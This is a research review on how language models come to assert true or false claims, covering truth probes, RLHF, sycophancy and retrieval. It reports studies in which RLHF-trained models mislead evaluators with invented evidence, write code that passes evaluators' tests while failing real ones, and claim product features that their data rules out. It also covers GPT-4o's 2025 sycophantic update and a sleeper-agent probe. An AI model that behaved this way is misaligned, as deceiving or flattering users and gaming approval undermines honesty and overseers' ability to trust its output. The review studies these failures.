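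Some of that gain probably came from learning the style of the test. Many of the questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. The 74% figure came from an automated judge, while human judges accepted only 58% of the answers, up from 32%. On 83 questions about misconceptions from a different collection, the same training raised truthfulness, as rated by human judges, only from 54% to 59%, which is well within the margin of error. The questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may score well partly because their training data included them.

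### Can a model tell which writers are reliable?

Joshi and colleagues propose the persona hypothesis to explain how a model could learn from text to prefer a correct minority view. Reliable writers may resemble one another, for example in their formal style or in the other facts they assert. Inferring what kind of writer produced a text helps a model predict what comes next. The model can then predict what a reliable writer would say about a topic, even if the more common claim is false.

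Experiments with Alpaca give some support to the idea that a model has something like a general setting for unreliable text. A simple classifier could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using only the model's internal activity while it read the question. Training on false answers cut truthfulness on a separate collection of misconceptions from 54% to 31%, a much clearer change than training on correct answers produced. It's hard to explain how false answers about some topics could cause errors about others without such a setting.

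Joshi and colleagues tested where such a setting might come from by training small networks on invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, one of which they labelled true. For instance, the true meaning might be addition (3 op 2 = 5) and the false one subtraction (3 op 2 = 1). Each equation began with a symbol for its "writer", and writers differed in how often they used the true meaning.

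In one experiment, a network saw writers A, B and C use four operators, but saw writers D to G use only three of them. In one version of the data, A and B were reliable on every operator and C was unreliable on every operator. In the other, A, B and C were each reliable on only two operators, in different combinations. The network then had to predict how G, who had been reliable on three operators, would use the fourth. It predicted the true answer after training on the first version, but tended to predict the false one after training on the second, because the writer most like G in that data was unreliable on the fourth operator.

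The network apparently computed both answers before producing one. Classifiers applied to its internal activity just before it answered recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever writer the equation came from. They were much less accurate at recovering answers to an unrelated operation. If large models work similarly, training for truthfulness might mostly change which stored answer a model outputs, without adding knowledge.

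But the network could not determine which group was telling the truth. The researchers labeled one of two meanings "true", and the network would have learned the same groupings if they had swapped the labels. It learned who agrees with whom, which helps only if accurate writers share something that inaccurate ones lack.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a network can learn to separate true statements from false ones without clues from style or identity. They suggest this is possible because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If a page calls the moon landing a hoax, a model can predict the text better by raising the probability that the page will also call the earth flat.

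They built a miniature version in which each training example consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and that subject's attribute, such as France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that works out from the first pair which case it is in can predict the last item better. With a very large number of possible attributes, this lowers its average penalty by

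H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The saving is one bit when ρ = 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99. Even at 0.99 the networks learned the distinction, though slowly. They memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches, but their internal activity cleanly separated true from false examples only after about 7,500.

Llama3-8B, which had no feedback training, behaved as the idea predicts. It gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times less probability when the two preceding sentences were false than when they were true.

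It is less certain that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text. In labelled news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two "certain-false" events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. However, the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a correct report that a strike did not take place would count as "certain-false". The figure therefore shows that denials cluster, not that falsehoods do. Ravfogel and colleagues also define the true attribute as the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. This works well for capital cities but could pick the wrong answer for a popular superstition.

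### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may separate true claims from false ones even when its answers don't. Each layer of the model produces a vector for every token in a sentence. Researchers look for a direction in the space of these vectors that separates true sentences from false ones, and they use a simple classifier, called a probe, to measure where a new sentence falls along it.

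Burns and colleagues introduced an influential method in 2022 that finds such a direction without being told which sentences are true. It relies on logic: a claim and its negation must have opposite truth values. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, set out how it works. The researchers take many claims, pair each with its negation, and record the model's vectors for both. The probe turns each vector into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the claim and p⁻ for the negation, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

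(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could minimize the loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement. With both terms, that output gives a loss of 0.25 per pair. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0, which are both confident and consistent, give 0.

Consistency is a weak test of truth, even if the probe hasn't reversed every verdict. A consistent probe might have found another property that can have opposite values for a claim and its negation, such as whether most people believe it or whether a character in the text does.

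Researchers can look for truth directly by training a probe on a model's internal activity as it reads sentences labelled true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues report that such a probe on Llama3-8B separated true from false statements about which languages people speak with over 95% accuracy. When they shifted the model's activity towards the probe's "true" end, the model tended to give the correct answer more probability, even after misleading sentences. Because a model trained on text alone can already distinguish true from false almost perfectly on simple, well-documented facts, a test of grounding or social feedback that used only such facts would leave little room for improvement. The test should also include claims that most writers get wrong or that nobody has written about.

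This ability is uneven. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks some well-known probes by measuring how well the wording of the sentences alone predicts the labels. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, where wording alone gave 49%. This is good evidence that the probes had learned something more general than vocabulary. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements were 55% accurate for a model with 70 billion parameters and 7% accurate for one with 13 billion, so the smaller model's probe got the answers almost exactly backwards.

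Negation causes a similar reversal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of a 32-layer version of Llama 3.1 that had been trained to follow instructions. The probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUROC close to 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. One direction worked for both kinds of sentence only in the middle layers. If the researchers had tested only positive sentences at an early layer, they would have wrongly concluded that they had found a direction that represents truth.

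No single place in a model seems to show whether a claim is true. For arithmetic and for claims that required counting several cities, true and false statements separated only in later layers. The directions separating them also carried over less well to claims that required more intermediate steps. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the direction and could make a probe work better on other simple facts.

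Context also changes the reading. Schouten and colleagues gave models a science question with a proposed answer, sometimes after a relevant premise, and used probes to read how true the answer appeared. With one probe on Llama2-7b, the average reading was 0.50 without a premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. Much of this change is reasonable, since evidence should affect a judgement, but an unrelated premise moved the reading about 90% as far as a relevant one, and a string of random characters moved it as far as a relevant premise. Probes trained on examples that included premises were steadier, but in most cases irrelevant text still moved their readings more than half as much as relevant text.

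They also compared OLMo-7B with a version trained to follow instructions. In its later layers, the instruction-trained version depended more on whether the context affirmed or denied a premise. They interpret this as a greater tendency to take earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with the model's own assessment. This tendency helps a model use reliable documents but also makes it easier to mislead with false ones.

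## What does human approval teach a model about truth?

Predicting text can teach a model to tell true claims from false ones without making it likely to assert the true ones. RLHF, the most widely used form of social feedback, can make true answers more likely only to the extent that raters' approval depends on truth, so what raters know and have the time and means to check matters a lot.

### How comparisons become a reward

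A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs one number, r(x, y). They commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

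If two answers have equal rewards, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability that the rater prefers it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards affect the fit. If both answers are false, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it higher.

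A reinforcement learning procedure then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the trained model's distribution over answers, π₀ is the starting model's, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has moved from the second. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the exact solution:

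π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)).

In an idealised picture, RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, so RLHF adds no knowledge and only moves probability among answers that the model could already produce. Real training approximates this formula, and what a model learns on one prompt can carry over to others.

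### Correctness, judgement and proxy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The first is correctness, which takes untimed experts or a full set of tests to establish. The second is the judgement of a person with limited time, who may miss a subtle error or approve an answer because it is long or assertive. Training optimises only the third, a proxy that is usually a reward model fitted to such judgements.

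The proxy can have flaws of its own, such as giving high scores to barely readable text, and anyone who reads the output will notice them. But if a flaw comes from the raters, a person who checks the output will probably share it and so fail to notice it.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) concludes from this gap that truth has no influence on the reward in RLHF. DeVilling argues that raters prefer confident, complete answers to "I don't know", so RLHF trains models to seem to know. In one example, a perfectly calibrated model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers but states them all flatly, so the reader can't tell that any of them is doubtful. That is a real problem, but the claim that truth has no influence is too strong, since raters who know the answer or can look it up will often mark a false one down.

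Early results support the milder view. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that on TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. Refusals count as uninformative, so refusing more often cannot explain the gain. But Lin and colleagues extrapolated from InstructGPT models of different sizes and estimated that one with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, about half the human score. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that also learned from human feedback and beat the original on the same test, but it could browse the web, so feedback may not explain the improvement.

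### An experiment that measured approval and correctness

Wen and colleagues compared approval with correctness on two tasks, using a model with 7 billion parameters for each. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

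For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models as alternative proxies. They fitted one to people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other, a general one, to choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who tended to write a few simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

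The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run each program. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions, written by the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
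|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance, and greater trust alone can't explain this. If correctness stayed constant while approval rose by 6.0 points and error by 15.6 points, the evaluators must also have accepted fewer of the right answers than before. They weren't making less effort either, since on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

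Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their evidence, though sometimes invented, was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which many of the faulty programs passed. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of them, but its error was easy to see.

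As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself and had evaluators judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than under the proxy rewards. In the reading task, the models weren't rewarded for good explanations, so their arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked "not sure". In programming, the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. The training procedure could evidently improve correctness when the reward measured it.

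### What the model and the rater could know

The models were small and the evaluators hurried, but the training data is a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reran part of the reading experiment. They found that each story had been cut to a few hundred tokens during training. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer had enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, which meant that training could mainly improve how persuasive the arguments were. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer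 letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both networks the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the story made a large difference. Even with the cut stories, though, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original decline also depended on other details.

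This rerun covered one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model would have misled people less. In the programming experiment, the prompt limit cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it. They agree that optimising for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strong the effect is in normal training.

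The original team said that limited information was part of the design because real raters face it too. That is a fair reason to limit what the reward model is shown, but a developer would normally let the language model read the document it is answering questions about. The control with the correctness reward somewhat supports the original team. If it used the same shortened stories, then the model could still learn something about the right answers, and the choice of reward mattered as well as the missing text.

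A model given the facts may still not report them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested shopping assistants that had a table of product features in their prompts. For the cheapest product, the table either confirmed the feature that the customer wanted, ruled it out, or left it unspecified. After they trained Llama-3-8B to maximise the customer's immediate satisfaction, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table ruled it out, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table left it unspecified.

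The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question about the feature. They concluded that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth more than confused about it. It became much less truthful, but its ability to judge truth seems to have largely survived. A larger language model played the customer whose approval was used in training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about real customers.

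Examining a model's internal activity may not always reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had detected faulty programs with an AUROC of 0.993 when they came from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. On their own RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. Unlike a model trained to sabotage code, which may carry some internal sign of doing so, a model rewarded for passing easy tests need not represent its programs as faulty.

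### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

The same mechanism produces sycophancy when the prompt contains the user's opinion, by turning a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief and, 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. A reward model that fits these raters exactly will score agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, optimisation raises this to 27% at β = 1 and to 65% at β = 5, assuming that all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers another.

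More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. For small β, comparing the average rewards is enough. Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, a few agreeing answers that almost everyone rejects can pull the average reward for agreement below that for correction. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's probability of agreeing. A model that almost always corrects the mistake has a p near zero and changes very little, so firm knowledge gives some protection.

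Shapira and colleagues added false beliefs to factual questions, using phrases such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the highest-scoring of N answers was chosen, sycophancy became more common on those prompts as N grew and less common on the rest. Correct answers therefore scored higher on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with DeVilling's claim. Even so, a model that had gone through RLHF was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

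Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. With ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, users rate the answers to their own prompts.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement,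 quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and gave no results for the update without the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

The checks before release missed the fault for a related reason. OpenAI's own evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. A trial that measured users' approval was unlikely to reveal a fault that such approval may have helped to cause.

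Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. The smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing is (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example above it is 0.41, which returns agreement to 20%. They have not tested whether this minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF better than cruder penalties do. Applying the penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement and a developer who already knows which beliefs are false, so it removes a bias towards approval without adding new information about what is true.

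### Better feedback from a single rater

Developers can also change the feedback itself. Some methods have models debate each other to help raters, while others combine several people's judgements. Even without these methods, a single rater can give better feedback by marking specific errors, checking answers more thoroughly, or waiting to see how a model's advice turned out.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave raters passages containing the relevant facts and had them mark individual errors: irrelevant text, statements that were wrong or that the passages didn't support, and missing information. A separate reward model for each type of error let training penalise a false sentence without lowering the score of the accurate sentences around it. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as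 comparing whole answers.

An automated checker rated 74.9% of the starting model's sentences as free of factual errors. Training on ordinary preferences raised this to 78.1%, and training on marked errors raised it to 81.6%. The checker also served as the reward model for facts, which gives training on marked errors an advantage, but human raters who examined answers to 200 questions also found that method the most accurate. Overall, the raters preferred the answer from error marking in 30.5% of cases and the one from preference training in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. Error marking therefore improved truth, measured as agreement with the passages, more clearly than it improved approval.

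The separate rewards also show that a model can become less accurate when accuracy isn't rewarded. On a development set, the starting model's factual score was 73.5%. After training on relevance and completeness without the factual reward, it fell to 64.0%, because the model tended to answer without using the passages. But preference training did reduce factual errors in this experiment, and a likely reason is that both the raters and the reward model could check answers against the passages.

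More time or better tools might help in the same way, but there is little evidence. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the task-specific reward model learned from raters who had no time limit, and the programming evaluators could run tests. People still accepted more wrong answers after RLHF in both set-ups, but neither tested the remedy fairly. However long the raters had spent, the reward model had no story against which to check an argument, and the programming reward had trained the model to pass just the sort of simple tests that evaluators wrote. An experiment would need to vary only the time to show whether extra time makes answers more truthful or only wins them more approval.

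Better evidence supports waiting for the consequences before asking for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In its version of ordinary RLHF, a shopper rates the assistant at the end of the conversation, so the rating depends on how the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Under RLHS, the shopper decides whether to buy, a model simulates the outcome, and then the shopper gives a rating. The simulated outcome of a given purchase doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the product, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating. Silver and Sutton apply the same principle when they prefer judging a cake after eating it.

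A language model again played the shopper during training. The researchers then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways. In the table, utility is −1 if the product lacks what the person needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product is suitable, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
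|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate approval, although one left people far worse off than the other. Training on hindsight also made the model somewhat more truthful outside shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, the average score was 0.44 for the starting model, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight. But the shopping assistant always had the product table in its prompt, so it mainly learned from hindsight to report the facts it had been given.

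In hindsight, people also see only the consequences of what they did. In the human trial, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If the assistant had wrongly told someone that none of the televisions was suitable, that person would have had no reason to lower their rating.

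## Does looking things up make answers truer?

Human feedback improves accuracy most reliably when the model and its raters can see the relevant facts, but most questions don't come with those facts. Retrieval, a widely used kind of grounding, finds documents for the model to use in its answer. A model with search can report facts it never learned in training, including ones newer than its training data. It still has to judge whether the documents settle the question and whether they are true.

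### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A system with retrieval turns the question into a search query, runs the search, selects some passages and has the model write an answer from them. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, write these steps as

x = f(q),  C = R(x),  y = G(τ, q, C).

Here q is the user's question and x is the query that f makes from it, such as "knuckle cracking arthritis study". The retriever R searches the web or a private collection and returns C, a set of short passages called chunks. The generator G is the language model, which reads an instruction τ, the question and the chunks, and writes the answer y. If the instruction asks for citations, the model also names a source beside each claim. It generates these names token by token, like the rest of its text, so the basic process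 doesn't guarantee that they are right.

In a common design, a neural network turns the query and every chunk into vectors, and the retriever picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's. Closeness reflects subject matter, so a page that warns against knuckle cracking and a page that debunks the warning may both rank highly. Splitting documents into chunks can also separate a table from its heading, or a rule from its exceptions.

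Early systems searched once and then answered. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer "agentic" design, in which the model decides after each result whether to search again, reason about what it has found, use another tool, or stop. This helps with a question such as who is married to the director of a certain film, because the system can't search for the spouse until it knows the director. It also lets mistakes build on each other. If the first search returns the wrong director, the second will find the wrong spouse even if it works correctly.

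In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) traced failures to particular steps, using tests run in August 2026 for a revised version of the paper. The 288 questions concerned facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as who now leads a company. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for answers to about nine in ten questions, but none got more than 72% right. Annotators sorted a sample of the failures into bad queries, bad sources, and mistakes in using good evidence. The last kind was the least common for every model.

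Kale also tried a simpler system that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. With it, the same four models got between 85% and 91% right. An unchanged model can therefore give many more right answers when a separate system does the searching. But the two systems used different search engines and procedures, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the built-in search was at fault.

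### Right, wrong and declined answers

Measuring what search adds requires knowing how models do without it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short-answer factual questions. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Without web access | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
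| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two small models at the bottom got about the same number of answers right, but the newer one declined to answer half the questions, whereas o4-mini guessed.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. At most 4.9% of its answers are therefore wrong, compared with 40% without search. Declining to answer more often can't explain the drop, because the share of right answers rose by 40 points. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are thought to contain errors, so there is almost no room left for improvement.

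SimpleQA is an easy case for search because every question has an answer, usually a published one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer that a model could properly give. Some rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), some ask about the future, and some are ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Each type comes with similar questions that do have answers.

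Across nine models, search raised the share of right answers on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The models correctly declined 54.7% of unanswerable questions without search and 47.7% with it. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from declining 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight declined an average of 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, while their right answers rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. So for most of these models, search added many right answers and made them only slightly worse at recognising questions they should decline.

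Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Kale gave the four models 783 questions about facts from before their training data ended, once with search and once without. Search raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 41.4% to 74.7%. Using search was optional, and the model used it on 681 of the questions. On those, it corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right answers wrong, or about nine corrections for each new error. The model got 143 wrong either way.

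The effect of search on confidence is less certain. Kale asked four models to state their confidence from 0 to 1 and found that calibration error rose in all of them when search was available, from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but the figures don't fit the accuracies in the same tests. GPT-5 got 90.7% right with search, so even if it had claimed complete certainty every time, its average confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 0.093. Search may well make models overconfident, since a page of results can look like support even when it doesn't contain the answer, but the size of the effect needs to be measured again.

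### When the passages don't settle the question

A search often returns relevant passages that don't contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if and only if the question has some plausible answer given the information in the passages. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place.

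For example, suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the passage reads "Ali lives in Paris". The context is insufficient, because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Contradictory passages are also insufficient if they give no way to choose between them.

The definition doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it can be used while a system is running, when nobody has that answer to compare with. But a passage giving the wrong birthplace also counts as sufficient, because the label measures whether the evidence is complete, not whether it is accurate.

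Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition of sufficient context, with one worked example in its instructions. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The researchers then labelled three sets of questions and looked at how models behaved with and without sufficient context. In one set, Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of cases lacked sufficient context.

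Retrieved passages raised the share of right answers and made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is appropriate, since a model that has found the answer should give it. But when the passages didn't contain enough information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They also made mistakes when the passages were sufficient, so better search alone would not have removed the errors.

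A rule to decline whenever the context is insufficient would also discard correct answers, since the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of those cases correctly. Some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In others, the passages contained one of the missing facts and the model supplied the rest. For instance, one question was about the role that the star of a certain film had played in a television series. The passages named the actress but not the role, so the model had to supply it. Joren and colleagues think that most of the correct answers came from what the models had learned in training.

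They therefore combined the model's own estimate that its answer was right with the label for whether the context was sufficient. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, used these two signals to predict the probability that an answer would be wrong, and the system declined to answer when that probability passed a chosen threshold. Among the questions that the models did answer, the share of right answers rose by 2–10%. The gain varied, and for the open model Gemma 2 27B on Musique, where it got only 18.4% right, the sufficiency label added nothing to the model's own confidence. This procedure improves truthfulness by better choosing which of a model's existing answers to withhold. They also trained models on examples whose answer was "I don't know", but the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

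Xie and colleagues offer a reason why search makes models less likely to decline to answer. They sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models declined only 16–20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer, but 89–99% of the time when every document indicated there was none. Documents of the second kind made up only 13–22% of what the searches found, because people seldom write down what isn't true, such as that tigers lay eggs. A model that finds nothing on the point may treat this as a reason to search again. When the researchers let o4-mini make more searches per question, its right answers levelled off after about seven searches, while its correct refusals kept falling.

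The comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the difference, because questions that attract plain denials may also be easier to recognise as faulty. When Xie and colleagues added ten documents per question stating that it had no answer, correct refusals rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the added documents ranked too low to reach the model, or that others outnumbered them. Telling the models that they could decline worked better, raising correct refusals from 50.2% to 60.2% while lowering right answers on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. That trade is worthwhile only if unanswerable questions are common enough.

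Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Xie and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so evidence about the strongest models of late 2026 is indirect. It suggests that the weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. On AbstentionBench, a separate collection of unanswerable and badly posed questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should decline to answer, up from 44% for o3. In LIT-RAGBench, models should decline to answer slightly more than half of the 114 questions because the evidence is missing, contradictory or cut off, and no model in the 2026 tests scored above 90% overall. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 without search showed that newer models aren't always more cautious.

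### Does the cited page support the claim?

Citations let readers check an answer only if the sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checked the first requirement by testing web addresses. Eight models with search invented 4.8% of the addresses they cited. Two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7%. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per question on average and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's cited 41 and invented 3.5%. About 10% of the addresses from OpenAI's agent failed to load, but most of those had once worked, so they weren't invented.

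Fan and colleagues also checked the second requirement. Their benchmark, HalluHard, starts conversations with 950 questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested is told to cite a source for each factual claim. A judge model then looks up the source, reads the relevant parts of its full text, and marks the claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. Programming answers rarely have citations, so there the judge looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and marks each response as a whole. The table gives hallucination rates with and without web search.

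| | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search helped both models a great deal with research and medicine, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus 4.5 on programming, where the rates rose slightly.

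A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites a paper that doesn't contain it, so these rates don't measure the share of statements that are false. A model without search has to cite from memory, which is hard for little-known papers, so part of the improvement may be in the citations rather than in the accuracy of the claims.

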